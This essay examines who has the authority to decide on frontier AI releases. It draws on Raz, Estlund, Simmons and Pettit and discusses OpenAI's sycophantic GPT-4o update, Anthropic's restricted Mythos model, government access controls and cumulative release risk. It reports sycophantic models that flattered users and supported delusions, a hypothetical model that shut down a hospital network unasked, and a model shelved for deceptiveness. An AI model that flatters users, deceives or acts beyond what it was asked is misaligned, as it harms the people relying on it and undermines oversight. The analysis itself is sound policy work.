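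Raz's thesis gives a patient much less reason to accept the decision. The approval doesn't require her to do anything, and it would be strange to tell her that she will serve her own reasons best by letting the panel decide how much danger she must live with. She may benefit from the panel's expertise, as most people benefit from aviation inspectors, but if the panel makes a mistake, the thesis gives her no reason to drop her complaint.

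### Estlund on honest mistakes

The philosopher David Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), defends a stronger kind of authority, which can bind even someone who knows its decision is wrong. In his main example, a jailer called Jason has watched a trial on television and knows that the jury ignored evidence clearing the defendant. The trial was fair and the jurors did their honest best. Jason could let the man escape without anyone finding out. Estlund thinks Jason may, and indeed must, carry out the sentence. For readers who doubt this, Estlund offers a version in which the convict did embezzle $1,000 but got 20 years, when anything over five would be indefensible. Few people think Jason should release him after five years.

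Estlund argues that a mistaken order has authority only if the procedure behind it tries to get the right answer and has some tendency to succeed, which he calls the "honest mistake" standard. Fairness alone is not enough. He imagines replacing the trial with a vote in which citizens, including the defendant, say whom they would like to see in prison. The vote is fair in the sense that everyone has an equal say, but nobody is trying to find out who is guilty. Jason could no longer say that somebody else had properly looked into that question, and the vote would give him no reason to lock anybody up. Applbaum's executioner, Sanson, couldn't meet Estlund's standard, because the regimes he served sent him many people for blatantly political reasons.

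Estlund also holds that some honest mistakes are too serious for an order to keep its authority. An order to torture a prisoner has no authority, however careful the court that gave it. More generally, an order loses its authority if the punishment is not even close to what a guilty person would deserve, or if the verdict is not even close to a reasonable reading of the evidence. If the mistake is less serious than that, Jason may protest through whatever channels exist or resign with due notice, but he may not quietly let the prisoner go.

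Suppose the panel puts the chance of a major attack at one in 100,000, while the engineer calculates one in 20,000, a risk she thinks is too high to justify release. If both figures are reasonable readings of the tests, Estlund's argument implies that she should object and then comply. If the panel dismissed a test in which the model shut down a hospital network without being asked, its conclusion isn't close to reasonable, and she doesn't have to help.

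In *The Weight of Authority in War* (2025), Estlund lists conditions that favour obedience, including that the authority has considered all the significant evidence the soldier has. An engineer with a test result the panel never saw therefore has a much stronger case for refusing than one who saw the same evidence as the panel and disagreed. Estlund also accepts that authority must lapse if the stakes are high enough, as when obeying would contribute to the imminent collapse of civilisation, though he doesn't think that killing innocent people obviously reaches that level. The AI models that most need careful review are also those whose worst outcomes are most likely to exceed this limit, so a panel's mistaken decisions about those models carry the least authority.

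Estlund's argument began with jailers but was meant to apply to soldiers, and much of the criticism concerns where its limits lie. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) objects that he doesn't adequately separate seriously wrong orders that are binding from those that aren't. Estlund concedes that "not even close" is vague. The engineer would have to decide for herself how bad the panel's mistake was, which is much of the judgement that the panel's authority was supposed to spare her.

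A further difficulty is that soldiers mostly harm people who live under a different government. Massimo Renzo (2025), who defends a view close to Estlund's, considers such cases especially pressing because the victims are not subject to the authority that made the mistake. A wrongly convicted man at least lives under the courts that failed him, which also protect him from other people's crimes. A patient in Nairobi has no comparable relationship with a panel in California. The panel's authority might excuse the engineer who switched the model on without giving that patient any reason to put up with the consequences.

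Estlund also sets a high standard for the process. For a decision to go to war, he looks for legally legitimate procedures, open public argument and a publicly recognisable tendency to fight only just wars. The public can see little of an AI company's internal review, so outsiders would have trouble recognising a good record even if the review had one.

### Simmons on useful institutions and the right to rule

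Estlund assumes that the soldiers' commanders have legitimate authority when the war is just. The political philosopher A. John Simmons (1999) explains in *Justification and Legitimacy* why that is a large assumption. Justifying an institution means answering the objection that nobody should have set it up, by showing that it is morally acceptable and better than doing without it. Showing that it is legitimate, in Simmons's strong sense, means showing that it has an exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply, and to use force on them if they don't.

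Simmons follows John Locke in holding that this right depends on an institution's actual dealings with each person, above all on that person's free and informed consent. He compares a state to an insurance company, which can be efficient, charitable and cheap without gaining any right to have you as a customer. A state does far more important things, but Simmons thinks usefulness alone gives neither of them a right over unwilling people.

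A review panel that prevents more harm than any alternative is therefore justified, but its good record doesn't oblige anyone to obey it. If a company has freely agreed to be bound by the panel, the agreement can cover the panel's mistakes as well as its correct decisions, provided that the panel keeps to the agreed terms and the arrangement isn't immoral. A hospital that never agreed isn't bound by any of the panel's decisions. This limit is stricter than Raz's or Estlund's because it doesn't depend on how good the panel is or how bad its mistake was. But on the position Simmons prefers, even people who aren't bound have moral reasons not to undermine justified institutions, and usually to support them.

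Immanuel Kant would have rejected this separation. He argued that people's rights are insecure as long as they depend on one another's goodwill, so everyone has a duty to accept a common legal authority, whether or not they consented to it. Simmons replies that someone who stays out of the arrangement but respects other people's rights doesn't obviously wrong them. That is a reasonable defence of someone who leaves others alone, but a poor one of a developer that decides on its own how much danger to impose on strangers. Even if Simmons is right that a regulator has no general right to be obeyed, people who never consented to it still have a duty not to harm others, and stopping a company from violating that duty doesn't require the company's consent.

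### What a company can claim

When a company calls a release legitimate, it may mean that it was entitled to decide, that others must not interfere, or that others must accept the result. People easily infer the last claim, which is the strongest, from the first, which is the weakest.

A private company is often entitled to decide for itself whether to release a product. It doesn't need anyone else's approval for a new spelling checker, for example. But if a model could seriously endanger outsiders, the company may decide only within limits set by somebody with a better claim to decide. Even within those limits, a company that is entitled to decide can still decide badly. A licensed driver is entitled to choose when to overtake, but he still has to pay for the damage if he chooses badly.

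The claim against interference needs a different kind of right. Jeremy Waldron argued in "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981) that a person can have a right to do something morally wrong. *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of class notes on the article, resolves the apparent contradiction by distinguishing a liberty from a claim-right. If I have a liberty to do something, I do no wrong by doing it. If I have a claim-right to do it, other people have a duty not to stop me. Someone who wins a lottery and spends it all on racehorses while a charity desperately needs money may be acting badly, and so have no moral liberty to do it. Other people may criticize him, but they still may not seize the money.

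A company has some rights of this kind. Rivals may not break into its servers to delete a model they think is dangerous, and an employee ordinarily may not sabotage a launch just because she would have waited another week. But the company would need much stronger rights to keep out a regulator. Ori Herstein argues in *Defending the Right to Do Wrong* that the strongest reason for such rights is personal autonomy, since people can't lead their own lives without some protected freedom to choose badly. Collins's argument about personal projects suggests that this reason doesn't extend to a company. The law may let a company make its own commercial decisions because that usually serves customers and investors, and legislators can narrow this freedom when it stops serving people. The lottery winner's right also concerns his own money, and it would not protect him if he bought explosives and stored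 them under a block of flats.

The demand that others accept the result is the hardest for a company to justify. Employees and users have agreed to something, which may give them a reason to go along with an ordinary mistake if they knew roughly what they were agreeing to. A hospital that never dealt with the company has no such reason. Approval from a proper public body would help the company more than its own review could, because the company's engineers, and perhaps citizens under that body's authority, would then have some reason to treat the decision as settled for now. They could still criticise the decision, ask for it to be reopened and seek compensation if it harmed them.

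### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one of its own mistaken releases in unusual detail. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported widespread complaints that the model flattered users excessively and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the model had also encouraged anger and impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health.

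The fault came from combining changes that had looked useful individually. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewards answers that score well on several measures, and the update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought users' ratings had probably increased sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

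Before launch, the update's results on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour, "generally looked good". In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length. Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it.

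The company then had to choose between the numbers and the testers' unease, and it launched because users had reacted well. By Sunday, April 27, it saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI says, with hindsight, that the launch was "the wrong call". The testers' warning was vague, and a company that cancelled every launch over a vague concern would rarely release anything. But the favourable A/B result was weak evidence that the update wasn't sycophantic, because people are likely to say they like a model that flatters them. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten in every 100 updates are seriously sycophantic, and that testers feel uneasy about six of those ten and 18 of the other 90. Six of the 24 updates that worry them are then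 seriously sycophantic, so their unease raises the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 25%. If users are equally likely to approve of seriously sycophantic updates and other updates, their approval leaves the chance at 25%. That would justify a delay of a few days for an update that OpenAI itself expected to be fairly subtle.

So the episode shows both a bad decision and a bad process, and the evidence against the process is stronger. OpenAI knew of the risk and didn't test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, while OpenAI used tests for problems such as deception more to track progress. The process did allow the decision-makers to wait, so they share the blame. By Estlund's standard, the mistake looks honest, but that isn't enough, because the procedure also has to address the question that matters, and nobody at the launch stage was responsible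 for doing that for sycophancy.

OpenAI also can't justify the mistake by pointing to its users' consent. On Simmons's view, consent binds people only if it is informed. Users had chosen to use ChatGPT, but OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance, and its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy, would sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and would publish the known limitations of even small updates. These changes address the process, which matters more for the next launch than whether somebody misjudged this one. OpenAI plausibly acted on its promise to block launches over behaviour at least once, in September 2026, when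 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. That decision doesn't establish that a tester with a vague worry can now stop a launch.

### Approval and legitimacy

If users' approval was a poor guide to whether the update was good, it would be an even poorer guide to whether OpenAI had the right to decide. To measure perceived legitimacy, researchers have to ask people directly who has that right, preferably in a way that separates their views of the process from their views of the outcome.

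A survey experiment can measure how much the process affects people's acceptance of a bad outcome by randomly giving them different versions of a story. In one version an independent panel approves a model's release, and in another the chief executive approves it alone. Half of each group reads that the release went well and half that it led to an attack. Everyone then says whether the decision-maker had the right to decide and whether they would accept the decision. Suppose that, among people who read about the attack, 30% accept the chief executive's decision and 45% accept the panel's. Using a panel would then have raised acceptance by 15 percentage points. This would be useful to a regulator because people who accept decisions they dislike are easier to govern without threats.

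But even a large effect of this kind would not establish that the panel was legitimate. Simmons points out that people have often come to believe in the rights of rulers who merely had irresistible power over them. If belief were enough, a government could make itself legitimate by indoctrinating its citizens, and a properly constituted one would lose its right to govern whenever its citizens were badly misinformed. Attitudes can be part of an argument for legitimacy, particularly when they show that people have freely agreed to something, but legitimacy can't consist of them. This matters especially for a company whose chatbot talks to millions of people every day. A chatbot that flatters its users might well raise their trust in the company without giving the company any better right to decide.

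## Whether a good decision can excuse an unaccountable process

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the model had revealed a danger to finance, critical infrastructure and national security. Anthropic offered the model only to partners it chose, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

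Plenty of people who distrust AI companies could approve of that decision. But no voter, regulator or court had given Anthropic the job of deciding which hospitals and banks would get such a tool first, and those it left out could appeal only to Anthropic. This is the reverse of the case of the honest panel that misreads a test, which had sound authority but gave the wrong approval.

### Living under a kind master

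The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the best-known argument that people can have a complaint even when a powerful person treats them well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he revives the Roman idea that a free person has no master. A slave whose gentle owner never gives her an order may do as she pleases for decades, but she still isn't free, because he could start interfering whenever he liked and she couldn't stop him. She probably knows this, so she takes care not to annoy him.

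Pettit calls this condition domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in her choices, meaning at his own discretion and without having to consider her interests or opinions. He dominates her as long as he has this power, even if he never uses it. His kindness therefore makes the domination more bearable but doesn't end it. To end it, she needs some control over him, such as a law he can't ignore and a court that will hear her. A judge who fines a motorist interferes with him but need not dominate him, because the judge acts under rules that the public controls and a higher court enforces.

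Pettit thinks interference has to be more or less intentional, but he includes acts for which we could accuse someone of negligence. A careless model release would therefore qualify, even if the company didn't set out to interfere with anybody's hospital. Withholding a model is a harder case, because refusing to sell something usually isn't interference. One of Pettit's exceptions is a pharmacist who refuses, for no good reason, to sell a medicine that a customer urgently needs. A hospital that can't get the best tool for finding holes in its own software is partly like that customer. Unlike the pharmacist, Anthropic had a good reason for limiting access, but the hospital couldn't make Anthropic consider its case.

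Pettit also warns against replacing private domination with public domination. A state strong enough to restrain every company can dominate both companies and citizens, unless people can contest its decisions before someone with the power to change them. So a republican who objects to Anthropic choosing Mythos's users will also object to an official choosing them without such a check.

### The reply from results

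Instrumentalists think that a body's claim to power depends on how it uses that power. Richard Arneson defends this view of democracy in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), arguing that we should choose political arrangements for their results. If Anthropic distributes a dangerous tool better than anybody else would, an instrumentalist thinks the hospital has no grounds for complaint.

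This reply is most persuasive when the stakes are high and no better body exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that selling a model to everyone creates a 1% monthly chance of a catastrophic attack, that restricting it to chosen partners cuts this to 0.4%, and that Congress needs two years to set up a proper licensing agency. Over that time, the chance of a catastrophe is about 21% without the restriction and 9% with it. It would be perverse to accept an extra 12 percentage points of risk to spare people the indignity of depending on a company's goodwill.

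Some critics also doubt that unused power matters as much as Pettit believes. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could subdue all his neighbours but prefers to live alone in the hills. He is so unlikely to bother anyone that Kramer sees little loss of freedom in living near him. On this view, we should ask how likely interference is. That is a fair point about the giant, but an AI company has investors, rivals and something to sell, so people who benefit from its restraint this year have reason to worry about whether it will continue next year.

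Thomas Simpson raises a different problem in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). He argues that any group strong enough to hold the powerful in check could also combine against somebody, so nobody can ever be wholly free of domination. A republican can answer that control comes in degrees, but she then has to ask what must be given up for each extra degree, which is the kind of question an instrumentalist asks.

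Procedures meant to keep government accountable can have considerable drawbacks. In *Nick Bagley on why we can't have nice things*, Lindsey interviews Bagley, a law professor whose article "The Procedure Fetish" (2019) attacked the belief that adding procedures makes government more legitimate. Bagley thinks agencies also earn legitimacy by doing their jobs well, and that elaborate procedures often favour the interests that can afford to use them. An AI regulator that needed three years of hearings to block a dangerous model would be accountable but too slow to be useful.

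But the invented figures compare restricting the model with selling it to everyone, so they don't show whether restricting it on private terms works better than restricting it on published ones. If Anthropic could write down its criteria for choosing partners in a week, and let rejected hospitals ask an independent panel to reconsider, the 12 points would not excuse its failure to do so. Good results can excuse a lack of accountability only as far as accountability would have prevented them. Sometimes it would, for instance if publishing the reason for a restriction showed criminals where to look.

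### When companies act alone

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the company's own estimate, though a plausible one. Somebody judging the decision could ask whether Anthropic chose too few partners or too many, and whether four months gave them enough time to repair their software, while somebody judging the process would ask why Anthropic got to settle those questions.

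On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced another act of restraint. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic was moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

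Some critics attacked the decision as too small. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Others doubted that one company's delay would achieve much while its rivals kept going. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Amodei answers that six weeks is a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

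Tech Trenches criticizes the process, asking how anybody outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's new rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later ones more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Anthropic had told investors in its October 26 prospectus that it had recently put off pretraining a model "for more than a month". That isn't an independent check, but because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something.

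Dave Karpf had raised the broader objection in September, when Amodei first called on the industry to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. But he notes that Amodei's company is winning the race, and recommends taking Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". His argument is close to Pettit's, since it doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere.

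The complaint about process is weaker against the pause itself than Tech Trenches implies. Nobody has a right to have Anthropic train a model in November, so it can wait without asking anyone. The same goes for a company that shelves a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, unless outsiders urgently need it. The complaint gets much stronger in January, when somebody will have to decide whether the weights are safe from theft. A wrong answer may harm people outside the company, so Anthropic can still owe them a check on its decision to resume.

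### When the government decides case by case

A national government has a better claim than a company to decide how much danger the public must bear, but it can also use its power at its own discretion. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign. The two share the same underlying model, but Anthropic designed Fable 5 for the general public and removed some safeguards for Mythos 5.

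Two weeks later the government partly reversed the order and let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Fable 5 was still unavailable, though people close to the talks expected it back soon. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but vetting its users was another kind of safeguard.

The June order could have been a sensible decision. A food agency that gets a credible report of contamination recalls the product before finishing its tests, and officials worried about a model's hacking skills could reasonably do the same. But a product recall normally follows rules on who may order it, what evidence they need and how the manufacturer can object. The June order had some legal basis in export controls, and Anthropic was fighting the government through legal and regulatory channels. However, export controls are meant to keep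 sensitive technology from foreigners, and this order ended up taking a product away from Americans too.

Influence on the order is also a concern. The US News article *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised security concerns about the models with senior officials before they acted. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also develops its own AI models. Jassy may have been right, and an executive who knows of a danger ought to report it. But most people who relied on Fable 5 couldn't put the opposing case to senior officials.

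On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and offered the model to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the authorities. Sam Altman judged the decision and the process separately. According to TechCentral, he had nothing against extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The company also objected that the restriction kept the model from developers, businesses and security professionals who could have used it. It accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but said that it shouldn't become permanent.

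President Trump had signed an executive order that month creating an officially voluntary system in which developers could offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the partner lists for both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme. The White House called participation "voluntary", which amounts to a denial that it approves releases. CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

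Both accounts could be partly true. A company may be legally free to refuse a request but still think it unwise to do so when the administration has just ordered a rival's best products shut down. No public evidence shows that anyone threatened OpenAI. In Pettit's view, no threat is needed, because people who depend on an official's goodwill will often do what they think he wants.

The government finished its testing framework in August but still hadn't published it by September 10, as CBS News reported. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still waiting for it on October 13. He calls the system "de facto" licensing and lists what remained unclear, including which models it covers, who may see the framework, and whether participating companies can share their models with other governments. Developers can hardly challenge a decision for breaking rules they haven't seen, and the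 public can't tell whether officials treat companies alike.

If CNBC's sources are right, the government took over Anthropic's job of choosing who could use Mythos, but may not have changed the list. An instrumentalist would see no difference if the list stayed the same. On the institutional view, this was some improvement, because voters can remove a president and courts can review what his officials do. But a rejected hospital still didn't know the criteria, and a foreign hospital had even less influence over the White House than over Anthropic, which might have wanted it as a customer.

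### The proposals of November 30

Amodei announced the training delay in an essay that also asked Congress to take some of these decisions away from companies like his. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and powers to pace the frontier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his call for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and reports that he wants to bar companies from training or deploying a model above a set level of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one.

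Amodei had described the power to block in more detail in June. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if the tests showed an unacceptable risk of one of these, and the law would include protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". This power differs from the June 12 order mainly in what officials would have to show before using it. The protections matter most on Pettit's view, and their value depends on details such as who hears a company's appeal and how quickly.

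In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman tie their proposal for proof of safeguards at each capability threshold to limits on how far the most capable AI may surpass people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the two essays differ mainly on who would decide. Altman and Brockman say society should choose the limit, but they propose an agreement among laboratories and give governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants a law. Both sides want common rules so that careful companies don't lose out to hasty ones, as Business Standard notes. An agreement among companies could achieve that if they all kept to it, but it wouldn't give the public any more control.

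Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One common objection is that such rules would protect the companies that proposed them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had called an earlier plan for a testing body "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait for approval while China won the race, and that the system would become "pure regulatory capture". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and shut new companies out of the market. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who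 could switch it off.

If compliance costs $30 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $30 billion in revenue, but 30% for one with $100 million. Amodei's threshold would exempt most small companies, because they don't train models that large. But a newcomer would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. Congress could reduce this problem by funding the tests publicly or by charging each company in proportion to its revenue.

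Capture is harder to prevent, because regulators of a new technology have to learn much of what they know from the companies they regulate. But capture is a stronger objection to the alternatives. Rival companies that agree how capable their products may be look rather like a cartel, even if their aim is safety. Private negotiations over each model's customers favour companies whose executives know the right officials, whereas a start-up could at least read a published rule and sue if the regulator ignored it. Le Pogam's complaint about unchecked officials is stronger, and Amodei has to answer it with those protections against arbitrary decisions. The complaint is a reason to write the protections carefully, and it counts equally against the unpublished framework.

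Amodei's interest in the outcome doesn't refute his proposal, but it does affect how much credit Anthropic deserves for it. A kind master who asks the legislature to abolish the power of masters is doing the right thing, since his kindness can't make anyone free. His neighbours would still be wise to have someone else draft the bill, because he has a stake in what it says.

### How long urgency can excuse it

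The Roman republic, where Pettit's tradition began, could appoint a dictator in an emergency. He could act without the usual checks, but a consul had to appoint him, and his term lasted six months at most. The political scientist Clinton Rossiter studied this and later emergency powers in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), and set out conditions for using them safely. Among other things, the person who will hold the power shouldn't declare the emergency, there should be a definite arrangement for ending it, and somebody else should decide when it is over.

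Anthropic met none of these conditions when it chose Mythos's users. It identified the danger, chose the response and decided how long to continue. That was excusable at the start, because somebody had to act and no public body had a procedure for doing so. The government did better in one respect, since the president has an electoral mandate and the courts can hear a challenge to his orders. But if the framework sets an end date for vetting customers case by case, the public has no way of knowing it.

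Some kinds of accountability take longer than others, so urgency can't excuse the lack of all of them for equally long. A company or an official may have to act within hours, but can usually publish reasons and criteria within weeks, leaving out whatever would help an attacker. An independent review might take a few months to arrange, and a statute might take years. The June 12 order could perhaps be defended as a response to an immediate threat. But by October 13, four months later, the government had had a finished framework since August. Urgency may explain why officials didn't consult the public while writing the framework, but it is a poor reason for not publishing it afterwards. Even if some of the tests have to stay secret, that wouldn't justify hiding who decides or how to appeal.

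The emergency could also go on indefinitely. Each new model brings new capabilities, so a company or a president could claim every few months that there is no time for ordinary procedures. The grace period should therefore start when a type of danger becomes known, and not restart with every release. The danger from models as good at hacking as Mythos was public by April 2026, so anyone restricting such a model in November had already had seven months to publish criteria and set up a way to appeal.

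Congress may take years to pass a law, or never pass one. An instrumentalist would let the company carry on as long as its decisions remained better than the alternatives. A republican can agree that the company should keep restricting dangerous models, since releasing them to everyone would leave people at the mercy of criminals instead. But if thezvi quotes him correctly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and a company that believes this can give up some of its discretion without waiting for Congress. It could sign a contract that lets an outside panel overrule its choice of partners, and give every hospital it turns away the right to a hearing within two weeks.

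## Whether releases that pass one by one are acceptable as a series

An AI company releases twenty models. Before each release, reviewers honestly estimate a 1% chance that the model will contribute to a grave harm, such as an attack that shuts down a region's hospitals. They decide each time that the benefits justify the risk, and they may be right every time. But they never consider whether the benefits of all twenty releases justify the combined risk. The case-by-case view is most vulnerable to objection here, because every decision can pass while the overall result looks unacceptable.

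### Twenty risks of 1%

If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the twenty releases does grave harm is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 0.82, which leaves an 18% chance that at least one does. With a hundred such releases, that chance would rise to 63%. To keep the total for twenty releases down to 1%, the company would have to hold the risk of each one to about one in 2,000, which is twenty times stricter than the limit its reviewers used.

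An 18% risk doesn't prove that the series was wrong, because benefits accumulate too, though perhaps not in the same way. A customer who already has the fourteenth model gains only the fifteenth's improvement over it, but the fifteenth still carries its own 1% risk.

Independence is also a strong assumption, since models from one company share training methods and safeguards. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company's monitoring software has a blind spot, and that each release has a 10% chance of causing grave harm if it does and no chance otherwise. Each release still carries a 1% risk when the series begins, but the chance of at least one harm in twenty releases falls to about 9%. The expected number of harms stays at 0.2, but they now tend to occur together. Correlated risks are therefore preferable if the priority is to avoid a first disaster, but not if it is to avoid several in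 quick succession.

Correlation also affects how much reviewers can learn from a clean record. If they knew for certain that each release carried an independent 1% risk, nineteen releases without incident would not change their estimate for the twentieth. With the doubtful monitor, ten releases without incident cut the chance of a blind spot from 10% to under 4%. A company can reasonably take some reassurance from that, but less if its models keep getting more capable, because a monitor that caught everything a weak model did may miss some of what a stronger one does.

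The trend in risk matters more than the starting figure. Suppose the first release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. If better safeguards cut the risk by a tenth with each release, the total risk over twenty releases is about 8%. If capabilities grow faster than safeguards improve and the risk rises by a tenth each time, the total is about 44%, and the last release carries a 6% risk. At the second release, the risk is 0.9% in one series and 1.1% in the other, and no existing test of an AI model can measure catastrophic risk precisely enough to tell them apart. A company's promise to stop and repair its safeguards after the first disaster does nothing to prevent that disaster.

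### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Reviewers often ask about a release's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists. The idea became prominent in a dispute about open models, whose developers publish the weights. In "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues objected that many warnings about such models didn't make this comparison with existing dangers. If a model explains how to grow a pathogen and a library book does too, the explanation alone doesn't show that the release made anyone less safe.

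Kapoor and his co-authors proposed that analysts identify a specific threat, establish the risk and defences that exist without open models, and then look for evidence of the risk that open models add. They also wanted analysts to ask how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and to state their assumptions. They concluded that research at the time was too limited to establish the marginal risk of many kinds of misuse.

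This was a reasonable demand for evidence about one class of models. It becomes dangerous as a standing rule, because each release changes the baseline for the next. Under a rule that permits any release adding no more than 10% to existing risk, the first release can raise the risk to 1.1 times its original level, and the second can add 10% to that. After ten such releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was, although every release met the limit. The same thing happens if ten companies release one model each, even though no company has added more than 10%.

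A fixed baseline would stop this ratchet, but it ignores copies and rival models, which can leave little point in withholding a model, as they did with GPT-2. A reviewer therefore needs to know both what the release adds to today's risk and how much that risk has changed since a fixed date.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses both fixed and moving baselines. A model reaches the High level for biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, and the High level for AI research is measured against what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. A model that reaches either level still counts as High even if last year's model was almost as dangerous. But when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other developers' models, a baseline that moves as they release new ones.

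### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

Since April 2025 the framework has also contained a clause for the case in which another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself, provided that it:

- rigorously confirms that the rival has done this;
- judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
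- acknowledges the adjustment publicly;
- stays more protective than the rival, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI argues that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed the clause as an improvement, though Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism.

The conditions offer more protection than critics might expect. If two companies adopted the same clause, they couldn't keep lowering each other's standards indefinitely, because each may relax its standards only while keeping them above the other's. Their standards would stop falling just above those of the least careful developer. But that developer may have no safety framework, so the standards could still fall very low.

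The condition about overall risk has a gap as well, because OpenAI would apply it to one adjustment at a time. If it treated a 3% increase as not meaningful, ten such adjustments could raise overall risk by about a third. A cap on the combined effect of all adjustments would fix this, but the framework doesn't include one.

The clause still appears to be in force while OpenAI rewrites the framework. The changes it announced in August tightened its practice. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes stronger monitoring, safeguards that start earlier in development, and more computing power for studying how models reason and act. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A rival that goes without the monitoring can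 use that computing power to build a better model, so OpenAI may be tempted to use the clause just when the safeguards start to work.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic used to promise publicly, without mentioning its rivals' conduct, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The promise was not quite absolute, because Anthropic could revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

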